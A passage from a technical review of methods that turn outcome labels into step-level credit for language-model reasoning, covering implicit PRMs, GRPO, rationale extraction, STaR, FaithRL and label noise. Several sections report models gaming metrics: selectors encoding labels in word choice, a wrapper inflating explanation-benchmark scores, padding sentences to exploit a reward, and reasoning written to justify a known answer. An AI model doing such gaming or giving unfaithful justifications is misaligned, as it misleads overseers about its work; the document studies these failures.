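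Σ_z π_ref(*z* | *p*) · [ π_θ(*p*) · π_θ(*z* | *p*) ] / [ π_ref(*p*) · π_ref(*z* | *p*) ]

The two factors π_ref(*z* | *p*) cancel. The remaining probabilities π_θ(*z* | *p*) sum to 1 over all continuations, which leaves π_θ(*p*) / π_ref(*p*). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

*q_t* = β · log( average of exp( r(*p* followed by *z*) / β ) )

So *q_t* summarises the scores that the ORM would give to all the reference model's continuations, with no need to sample them. It acts as a step value, and the step reward, which is the difference between two successive values of *q*, acts as an advantage.

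The summary *q* gives extra weight to high scores, and a smaller β increases that weight. If two equally likely continuations score 0 and 1, *q* is 0.51 with β = 10, close to the average, and 0.93 with β = 0.1, close to the maximum. As β grows, *q* approaches the average, as in a soft label, and as β shrinks toward 0, it approaches the maximum, as in a hard label.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between these two extremes could be more accurate than either, but this doesn't follow because a soft label is already an unbiased estimate of the step value. The identity concerns only the ORM's own scores, which is a more serious limitation. If the ORM overrates solutions that use a false mathematical identity, *q* predicts those inflated scores exactly.

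Totals alone don't identify step rewards, but this construction would determine every token's share if the scores of all possible solutions were known. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to 1, so the model cannot move reward freely from one token to the next. However, Yuan and colleagues trained on only eight solutions per problem. Even with complete scores, the shares would describe changes in the expected score under the reference model, which is not the same as correctness.

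### The link to preference optimisation

The log-ratio comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023), a common way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model. For a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( r(*y_w*) − r(*y_l*) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and r is the same β-weighted log-ratio. Any model trained with DPO therefore already contains token rewards, together with its reference model. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted them in 2024 as an implicit value function over tokens. Yuan and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on DPO's loss. The cross-entropy on separate right and wrong solutions also works, so a trainer needs no pairs. Zhang cautions that such ratios remain proxies for credit until somebody checks them against real continuations or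 interventions.

DPO pays no direct attention to how the total is divided. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, add some guidance from a second set of token rewards. They prompt a language model to rewrite a response so that it becomes better, and separately so that it becomes worse. They then compare the probability of each original token under the two prompts:

token reward = σ( log( p(token | "better" prompt) / p(token | "worse" prompt) ) ) − 0.5

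A token that is three times as likely under the "better" prompt gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. These rewards don't add up to any sequence-level score, so Zhou and colleagues use them only to influence DPO's own token rewards slightly. Their method beat plain DPO by up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 points on Arena-Hard, two tests of instruction following. The prompts describe a better response as correct and concise, and a worse one as incorrect and verbose, so a token can get credit for style alone.

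### Shared openings in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit, based on how the run's score compares with the group's average. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this is equivalent to step-level credit when several runs begin with the same tokens.

Suppose a group has six solutions. Three share an opening, and one of those three is right. Two of the other three are right. The group average is 1/2, so the solutions with the shared opening have advantages of +1/2, −1/2 and −1/2. These advantages all apply to the same opening tokens and sum to −1/2, so the update to those tokens is the same as if each of the three solutions had given the opening a credit of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The 1/3 is the fraction of solutions with that opening that are right, which is a soft label from three rollouts.

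The proof assumes that all tokens in a group count equally in the loss and that the trainer makes one update per batch. Sullivan and Koller trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, though a single shared first token was enough to count. They also found that the shared portion grew sharply as training converged. Once a solution diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens get only outcome credit, so an error deep in a long solution gets no label of its own. When only two solutions share an opening, the opening's label is estimated from two rollouts, with a standard error of up to 35 percentage points.

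The example also shows a flaw that Sullivan and Koller identify. Training makes the shared opening less likely even though one correct solution begins with it, and the penalty counts three times because three solutions contain it. Sullivan and Koller propose dividing each token's contribution by the number of runs that share it. In one version of a toy task where the best path began like several bad ones, ordinary GRPO never chose the best path at the end of training, while the modified version chose it 75% of the time. On five mathematics benchmarks, with two small models and two settings each, the modified version did better in 15 of 20 comparisons.

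### How well split scores find errors

The EurusPRM models, published in 2025, use the implicit PRM approach and have 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared them with other reward models. The table gives each model's ProcessBench F1, the percentage of error-free GSM8K solutions in which it found no error, and the average accuracy over seven benchmarks when it was used to choose among eight answers.

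| Reward model | ProcessBench F1 | Sound GSM8K solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 42.0 | 61.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 91.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 95.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 38.9 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
| Majority vote | | | 66.2 |

The EurusPRM models and the Math-Shepherd model have almost the same F1, but they make different mistakes. The Math-Shepherd model accepts nearly all sound GSM8K solutions but misses many errors. The EurusPRM models wrongly flag errors in more than half of those sound solutions. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, they accept only about one in five sound solutions.

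Long solutions are probably part of the reason, since every additional sound step is another chance for a false alarm. The log-ratio also tends to drift downward. In text sampled from the reference model, each token's expected share is never positive, because it equals −β times the divergence between the two models' predictions. Longer text therefore tends to have a lower total, even if nothing is wrong with it.

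Zhang and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter ORM in the table on fragments by cutting each solution after every step and having the ORM score the pieces. The ORM was much better than majority voting at choosing complete answers, but it wrongly reported errors in more than half of the error-free GSM8K solutions. A PRM of the same size from the same developers, trained on filtered step labels, accepted 97.9% of those solutions and reached an F1 of 78.3. The ORM's poor result on fragments is therefore not due to a lack of size, though the ORM still beat several smaller PRMs.

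The final answer also seems to dominate the step scores. In more than 40% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, the EurusPRM models gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer. Two other PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to developers tuning PRMs for Best-of-N. Explaining away could have the same effect, since the last step often reveals the result more clearly than the step that caused it.

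The EurusPRM models compare more favourably on solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. They located 24% and 27% of the errors in these solutions, compared with 14% for the Math-Shepherd model and 38% for the model trained on PRM800K.

### What cheap credits are good for

Yuan and colleagues report better results for choosing answers than those of the EurusPRM models. They trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and selected from up to 64 answers by three generators. The DPO version averaged 50.4% and the cross-entropy version 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd and 45.7% for AutoPSV. Math-Shepherd's labelling and training took about 39 times as much compute as the cross-entropy version.

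But the untrained reference model reached 45.8% when it ranked solutions by its own probabilities, so outcome training added less than five points. A model can also be a good implicit PRM without being a good solver. The DPO version solved only 25.8% of MATH500 by itself, down from 45.2% before training.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd step labels, but its average did not improve (50.4% before, 50.1% after). One explanation is that both kinds of credit derive from the same final answers, and rollouts added noise but little new information. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, because these labels were noisy and a different training method might have used them better. The experiment also measured only how well the model selected answers, so an improvement in finding errors might not have shown.

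The best argument for splitting a score in reinforcement learning is that the credits may not need to be accurate. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's credit for each token, with a standard deviation as large as that of the credits, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. Training with these noisy credits still worked better than putting the whole reward on the last token. This fits RUDDER's theorem, which requires only the right total, and suggests that some of the benefit comes from rewarding tokens earlier rather than from rewarding the right ones. Li and colleagues write that RED cannot accurately reward individual reasoning steps, and that using it to improve mathematics or programming would be difficult without specialised data.

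## Extracting the reasons for a label

Rationale extraction, the third family of conversion methods, picks out the words that justify a label. If a film review has the label "negative", the rationale might be "the plot makes no sense", and marking those words turns one label for the review into labels for its parts. Researchers also use "rationale" for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A trainer can keep this reasoning whenever the answer is right, which in effect labels every step as good. Either kind of rationale can be bad even when the label or answer is correct.

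### Selecting words from a text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A selector reads the whole review and chooses some of its words, and a predictor sees only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating of, say, the beer's look. The ratings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, were the only labels. If *z_t* is 1 when the selector chooses word *t* and 0 otherwise, the loss is

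loss = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · Σ *z_t* + λ₂ · Σ |*z_t* − *z*_{t−1}|

The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word. The λ₂ term penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Suppose a review reads "The beer looks cloudy and dull but smells wonderful", and its rating for look is 0.2. The comparison of some possible selections below uses λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.02 and invented predictions.

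| Selected words | Predicted rating | Squared error | Length penalty | Switching penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| the whole review | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.090 |
| cloudy … dull | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.103 |
| **cloudy and dull** | **0.25** | **0.003** | **0.03** | **0.04** | **0.073** |
| smells wonderful | 0.90 | 0.490 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.530 |

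The selector finds good selections by trial. It samples several for each review, and training makes those with a low loss more likely.

People had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect of the beer in about 1,000 test reviews. The selector chose only 7 to 14% of the words, and 96% of its words for look, 95% for smell and 80% for palate were in sentences marked for that aspect. Ranking words by a network's attention weights gave 81%, 88% and 65%. The test is lenient because any word in a sentence about the beer's look counts as correct, even if it has nothing to do with the reviewer's verdict.

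### Right predictions from the wrong words

The loss requires only that the predictor can recover the label from the selected words. Since the selector reads the whole text, it can work out the label and encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example, in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor only has to recognise where the word came from. Its predictions are perfect and the rationale is only one word long, but that word does not explain the label.

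Something similar seems to have happened in the paper's experiment with Lei and colleagues' model, which was trained to classify short descriptions of a beer's look. The model mostly selected colour words. In one positive review, it chose the dark colour and ignored the praise for the foam. The paper suggests that the two networks may have divided the colours into a positive and a negative group. But the colours may not have been a code, since reviewers may prefer dark beers.

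A better check is to train another predictor on the words the selector left out. If the rationale contains the real evidence, this predictor should do badly. A classifier given the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

| Method of selecting about eight words | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
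| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for leftover evidence | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector in the third row predicts the label from the whole text, then uses that prediction when choosing words. The eight words it chose as the rationale gave almost the same accuracy as the full text, but so did the remaining words. Removing the rationale destroyed less of the evidence than removing random words did.

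The penalty in the last row comes from a third network, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If L_p is the prediction loss from the selected words and L_c the loss from the unselected ones, the selector pays

max( L_p − L_c + *h*, 0 )

which is zero only if the unselected words predict the label worse by at least the margin *h*. The first-word code incurs this penalty because it leaves nearly all the evidence unselected. In the experiment, the penalty reduced the accuracy from the remaining words by 12 points and cost less than two points of accuracy from the selected ones.

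*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes how a selector can create spurious correlations even in a clean dataset, where the trivial parts of a text are independent of the label. For example, full stops occur in both positive and negative reviews. But if the selector picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, punctuation correlates perfectly with the label in the predictor's input.

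### Words that merely accompany the label

Some misleading patterns are in the data itself. Beers that look good also tend to smell good, and in Lei and colleagues' dataset the average correlation between the ratings of two aspects was 63.5%. "Smells wonderful" is therefore fair evidence that the reviewer liked the beer's look, but it isn't the reason for the appearance rating. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the usual criterion for selecting words, maximum mutual information, which favours the words that best predict the label.

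Lei and colleagues avoided much of the problem by filtering their training data. For each aspect, they kept only reviews whose rating for that aspect was hard to predict from the other ratings, which left 80,000 to 90,000 of the 1.5 million reviews. They did not evaluate taste, because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50% after this filtering. Their high precision is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary reviews.

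Another remedy is to add edited copies of the texts. An editor could change "cloudy and dull" to "clear and bright", raise the rating for look and leave "smells wonderful" unchanged. The remark about smell would then occur equally often with good and bad looks. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that perfect edits like this would remove the misleading information entirely. But to make them, the editor must already know which words describe the look, and those are the words the selector is supposed to find.

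Chang and colleagues compare data from different environments, such as different review sites. Suppose nine in ten good-smelling beers also look good on one site, but only six in ten on another. A predictor that knows the site can then get more out of "smells wonderful" than one that doesn't. For "cloudy and dull", knowing the site makes no difference. They train the selector to choose words for which the two predictors do equally well. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021), which applies the method to abusive posts, writes this condition as

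H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, given the selected words Z and, on the left, the environment E. The method cannot detect a misleading correlation that is equally strong everywhere.

If "cloudy and dull" is still in the review, deleting "smells wonderful" changes the chances of a low rating no more than deleting "the" would. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) therefore has the selector choose the words whose removal changes the prediction most. On six datasets, this improved the overlap with human-marked words by up to 10.4% over recent methods based on mutual information.

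### Testing a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each label. The simplest test is agreement with these marks, for example the F1 score over tokens. Two other tests need no human marks. If *m*(text) is the probability that a model gives to its original prediction when it reads a text, then

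comprehensiveness = *m*(full text) − *m*(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = *m*(full text) − *m*(rationale alone)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the example review is negative about the beer's look. Without "cloudy and dull", its confidence falls to 35%, and with only those words, it is 85%. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

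DeYoung and colleagues' results show that a correct prediction reveals little about the rationale. On film reviews, a selector and predictor trained only on labels reached an F1 of 0.920 for sentiment but a token F1 of 0.322 against human marks. On a fact-checking dataset and a reading-comprehension dataset, the words such models selected had no overlap with the human marks. When the researchers also trained the selector on human marks, the overlap rose to 0.234 and 0.456, while label-prediction scores changed by less than one point.

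The tests that delete words also have a weakness, because they feed the model unnatural texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this with a wrapper that detects when a text has been cut down for a test and adjusts the model's output. On a set of yes/no questions, the wrapper raised the combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency score of attention-based rationales from 0.04 to 0.75, while the F1 for answering the questions stayed at 58.4. Different tests can also give conflicting results. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the words people mark do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

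### Plausible and faithful reasons

The tests can disagree in this way because they measure different qualities. A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if the model relied on it. DeYoung and colleagues separated the two by ranking the words of film reviews in several ways for the same classifier. One ranking used the classifier's attention weights, and another used LIME, which repeatedly removes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

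| Ranking of words | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The attention ranking agreed with people much better than LIME's ranking did, which was hardly better than chance. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest had a larger effect on the classifier, so someone who judged the rankings by how sensible they looked would have picked the less faithful one.

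The comparison somewhat favours LIME, because LIME finds words by deleting them and the test measures the effect of deletion. The same words can also be both plausible and faithful. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME ranked words better than attention did by both measures.

A selector and predictor do not guarantee a faithful rationale. DeYoung and colleagues treat such rationales as faithful because the predictor receives only the rationale. In the first-word code, however, the predictor relies on the selected word, but the selector has already made the real decision using the whole input.

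### Keeping reasoning that reaches the right answer

Language models can write out their reasons, which gives trainers another way to get rationales from coarse labels. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. Their procedure, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats a simple loop:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
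2. The trainer keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes new reasoning that leads to it.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on all the reasoning that ended in the right answer, with the hints removed, and uses the result for the next round.

The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers directly. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A fine-tuned GPT-3, which was 30 times larger, scored 73.0%.

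*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the training objective as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept data, so for each kept solution the model minimises

loss = −log π(reasoning, answer | question)

Every token has the same weight, so training also reinforces any wrong or irrelevant steps.

How much bad reasoning passes a check of the final answer depends on how easily it can reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and gets all of those right, while its bad reasoning reaches the right answer only by chance.

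| Type of question | Chance that bad reasoning is right | Share of kept reasoning that is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Open numerical answer | 2% | 3% |
| Five options | 20% | 23% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 43% |

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list examples of bad reasoning that led to right answers. In one, the question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, and the model's reasoning was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree". They call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for tasks where guessing often succeeds.

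Sampling more varied solutions made the problem worse because it gave the model more chances to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense.

### Justifying an answer that is already known

The hint in step 3 exposes the model to problems it could not solve. Without hints, GPT-J learned to add numbers of one length at a time. With them, it could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round. A known answer can also help in finding a derivation, because one can work backwards from it.

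But the hint weakens the filter. A right answer is much weaker evidence of good reasoning when the model only had to copy it than when the model had to find it. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key gives "train station". The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was the train station. The filter accepted this solution, although the reasoning supports a different option. In these experiments the model had also seen hints during training, and it had apparently learned that the hinted answer is always right.

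A more skilful model would have written a more plausible argument for the train station, but not a more faithful one, because it would still have had the answer before writing the argument. The trainer removes the hint before fine-tuning, so the training example presents a justification as if it were the reasoning that led to the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well each justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those of the untrained model. Their rankings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The rationales also came from a version trained without hints, so the result is not evidence about the effect of justifying known answers.

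### Training on the good parts of successful solutions

*ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the outcome filter but does not assume that every part of a successful solution is good. It reuses solutions that a model wrote earlier in its training. A program checks the final results, then a language model (GLM-5.2) reviews each successful solution and marks the spans worth imitating. In mathematics and programming, these spans must make sense on their own and contain the complete answer. A second review looks for remaining errors, and the procedure drops a solution if it cannot recover a sound version from the text.

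If *m_t* is 1 for a token in a marked span and 0 otherwise, the loss is

loss = −Σ *m_t* · log π(token *t* | all earlier tokens) / Σ *m_t*

The unmarked text stays in the context, but the model does not learn to write it. In one example, a solution first gives 1,024 possibilities, then corrects the number to 1,007 to account for an overlooked constraint. Training on the correction with the mistake still visible can teach the model to recover from such mistakes without teaching it to make them.

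The procedure rejected 22% of the successful mathematics solutions and 5% of the successful programs. Some of the rejected solutions may have been sound ones whose spans the reviewer could not locate reliably. Near the start of training, the procedure excluded 12% of the tokens in the mathematics solutions it kept and 23% of the tokens in the programs it kept. By the end of the first 100 steps, it excluded 9% and 28%, so successful programs had not become cleaner. The excluded text in mathematics was mostly mistakes the model later corrected, and in programming it was mostly redundant exploration.

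The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on different versions of the data. The table gives average benchmark scores after two runs of reinforcement learning, one in mathematics and one in programming, and after a mixed run in which the model learned from several teacher models.

| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Programming | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| All successful solutions, every token | 76.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
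| Accepted solutions, every token | 76.3 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| Accepted solutions, marked spans only | 77.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 |

Imitating every successful solution in full lowered two of the three averages. Selecting spans helped in all three runs, and most in the mixed one. On SWE-bench Verified, selecting spans raised the score from 64.2% to 68.4%, while imitating successful solutions in full raised it to 65.2%.

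This is good evidence that the marks are useful for training, but less direct evidence that they are correct, because the scores measure only results. In the mixed run, the score for following instructions also rose by more than five points when the researchers switched from every token to marked spans. They had left the instruction-following answers unmasked, so removing bad reasoning from those answers can't explain the gain. The marks also come from another model's judgement, so the outcome label determines only which solutions that model reviews.

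### Rewarding steps that the source supports

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, February 2026) applies step labels during reinforcement learning. The models answer questions about a given passage, and a step is "faithful" if the passage supports it. Such a step may not be faithful in DeYoung and colleagues' sense, because the passage can support a step that played no part in producing the answer.

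They found that right answers often came with unsupported reasoning. On questions about news articles, 67% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were supported by the article, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were supported throughout. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the answer, made the final answers better supported but the reasoning less well supported.

Unsupported sentences can cause errors later, even if the original answer was right. Nie and colleagues took solutions with a right answer but unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five for each case.

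FaithRL uses a small checking model to compare each sentence with the passage. If the final answer is right, a supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one gets −1. A model can exploit this reward by writing supported sentences that add nothing, so a sentence that closely resembles an earlier one loses 0.2, a second repetition of the same sentence loses 0.4, and so on. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1, including those in sound steps.

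FaithRL also cuts a solution at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new ending from that point. If the original solution earns R and the new one earns R′, the shared opening receives the average, (R + R′)/2. Relative to that average, the new ending gets (R′ − R)/2 and the old ending gets (R − R′)/2. GRPO gives similar credit to shared openings, but FaithRL chooses where the solutions separate.

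The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets. Accuracy is the F1 overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B: accuracy | DeepSeek 1.5B: supported answers | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 66.2% | 69.3 | 90.1% |
| GRPO | 38.7 | 77.3% | 69.9 | 81.8% |
| FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8% | 73.7 | 91.5% |

Only part of the gain comes from the sentence labels. FaithRL also penalises repeated phrases, and without that penalty the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 62.3 to 54.7. Without the new continuations, accuracy fell to 54.3 and the share of supported answers dropped to 67.2%, about the same as before training.

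The reasoning itself did improve. In the DeepSeek model's right answers about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21% to 7.5%, as measured with a larger model than the one that supplied the rewards. Nie and colleagues also used a step-by-step ablation to identify the sentences most relevant to each answer, and the unsupported share of these fell from 19% to 5%.

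## What a reward model inherits from faulty labels

A PRM learns from its labels even when they are wrong. If labelling errors were random, a large dataset would mostly average them out, but when errors follow a pattern, the PRM can learn that pattern.

### When labelling errors wash out

With enough data and a flexible enough network, a PRM's score for a step approaches the probability that a step like it has a positive label. For example, if the training data contain many steps that a PRM cannot distinguish from one another, and 70% of them are labelled 1, the score that minimises the cross-entropy over those steps is 0.7.

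Let η be the true probability that such a step is right. Let α be the chance that a wrong step gets a positive label, and β the chance that a right step gets a negative one. These two chances are the flip rates. Positive labels come from right steps with a correct label and wrong steps with a false one, so

score = (1 − β) · η + α · (1 − η) = α + (1 − α − β) · η

If α and β are the same for every step and sum to less than 1, the score rises with η, and the PRM ranks steps in the right order despite the errors. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a step that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.84, and one that is 20% likely to be right scores 0.42. If α and β sum to 1, the labels carry no information, and if they sum to more than 1, the order reverses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, uses the same formula to describe how errors weaken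 the signal in reinforcement learning.

Constant flip rates still cause problems. In the example, the gap between the two steps shrinks from 0.70 to 0.42, so detecting it equally reliably takes nearly three times as many labels. A threshold of 0.5 on the score also accepts any step with η above 0.33, including those with η below 0.5, which are more likely wrong than right.

A PRM trained on faulty labels can rank solutions in the wrong order even when it ranks individual steps correctly. Suppose one solution has ten steps that are each 80% likely to be right, and another has nine steps that are certainly right and one that is certainly wrong. Multiplying the true probabilities gives 0.11 for the first and 0 for the second, so the first is better. Multiplying the PRM's scores gives 0.08 and 0.12, which ranks the second higher. Using each solution's lowest step score instead keeps the right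 order.

### When they do not

The argument fails if the flip rates differ between kinds of step. Suppose one solution to a problem uses an unfamiliar method and its latest step is probably valid, but the completer reaches the right answer from valid steps of this kind only 10% of the time. Another solution to the same problem uses a textbook method and its latest step is probably a slip, but the completer recovers from such slips 30% of the time. A hard label from eight rollouts marks a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. It would mark a valid step of the first kind as wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and a slip of the second kind as correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The other two flip rates in the table are invented.

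| | Unfamiliar method | Textbook method |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the step is right, η | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score with constant flip rates (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Chance that a wrong step gets a positive label, α | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Chance that a right step gets a negative label, β | 0.43 | 0 |
| Score with these flip rates | 0.52 | 0.95 |

For each method, the flip rates sum to less than 1, so the PRM would still correctly rank two steps that use the same method. Across methods, however, it scores the step that is probably a slip higher than the one that is probably valid, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this ranking.

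Flip rates can also depend on difficulty, writing style or the completer's skill at a topic, just as they depend on the method here. If the PRM can detect the relevant feature from the text, as it can with an unusual method or a hard-looking problem, it can learn how the flip rates vary with that feature. Otherwise, it learns only their average.

Label flip rates that vary with problem difficulty do harm when a test applies one threshold to every problem, as ProcessBench does with a PRM. Best-of-N is protected if the flip rates depend only on the problem, because it compares solutions to the same problem and the rates are constant within each comparison.

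Real flip rates vary. Ding and colleagues show this directly for step labels, finding that premature errors cluster on questions the completer finds hard. For verifiers that judge whole answers, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. As the generator got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%.

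Even the program that compares a rollout's answer with the answer key makes systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested such programs on rewritten forms of correct answers, all of which they should have accepted. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. A program that rejects an answer because of its notation tends to reject every rollout that writes the answer that way, so the valid steps before it appear to have no chance of leading to a correct answer.

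### Three sources of labels

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared three ways of labelling steps by training the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model on each. Two of the PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models. For the first, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models labelled the steps by completing each partial solution eight times. For the second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each step directly. A third PRM was trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K, and a fourth on the public Math-Shepherd data. The table shows each PRM's F1 on the four ProcessBench problem sets, which range from school mathematics to olympiads, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks when it chose among eight answers.

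| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model as judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

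The reward model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with less than a third as much data. This comparison is not quite fair to either the human labels or the other methods, because the human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, contains different solutions, all to MATH problems. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both were used to label the same solutions.

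Rollout labels gave the best results on GSM8K but much worse results on olympiad problems, which is the pattern that difficulty-dependent flip rates would produce. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted 91.2% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench, where the judge-labelled PRM accepted 97.1% and the human-labelled one 87.3%. On hard problems, the completers often fail after valid steps, and the PRM apparently learned to reject such steps. Rejecting more solutions did not make it better at finding real errors, since it located only 12.7% of them on OlympiadBench.

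The PRM trained on judge labels, by contrast, seems to have learned the judge's leniency and exaggerated it. The judge itself has a ProcessBench F1 of 61.2, about 15 points above the PRM. On OlympiadBench, the judge located 38.7% of the errors and accepted 92.6% of the sound solutions, while the PRM located 24.7% and accepted 97.1%. The same shift occurred on the other three sets. The PRM is about a tenth of the judge's size, which must explain some of the loss. But if it had only made more random mistakes, it should have accepted fewer sound solutions than the judge did.

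### Why choosing answers reversed the order

The three main label sources rank in the opposite order in Best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because Best-of-N measures whether a reward model can predict correct answers, and generators often reach correct answers through flawed steps. The team manually checked solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share, more often on harder problems.

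In the face-mask problem, a solution reaches the correct answer of 12 but claims that there are two days in a day. A PRM that detects the false claim gives this solution a low score. If another candidate has a wrong answer and an error the PRM misses, Best-of-N selects that candidate, and the PRM is penalised even though it scored the face-mask solution correctly. A PRM that estimates step value avoids this problem, because a false claim still has a high value if it doesn't make the correct answer less likely.

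This explanation is sound, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The three PRMs' scores span only one percentage point, and all three did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. About two-thirds of the rollout PRM's lead over the human-labelled PRM comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the rollout PRM scored 41.9% and the human-labelled PRM scored 37.1%. The human-labelled PRM was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. The reversal also did not appear with the public Math-Shepherd data, which gave a lower Best-of-8 score than PRM800K.

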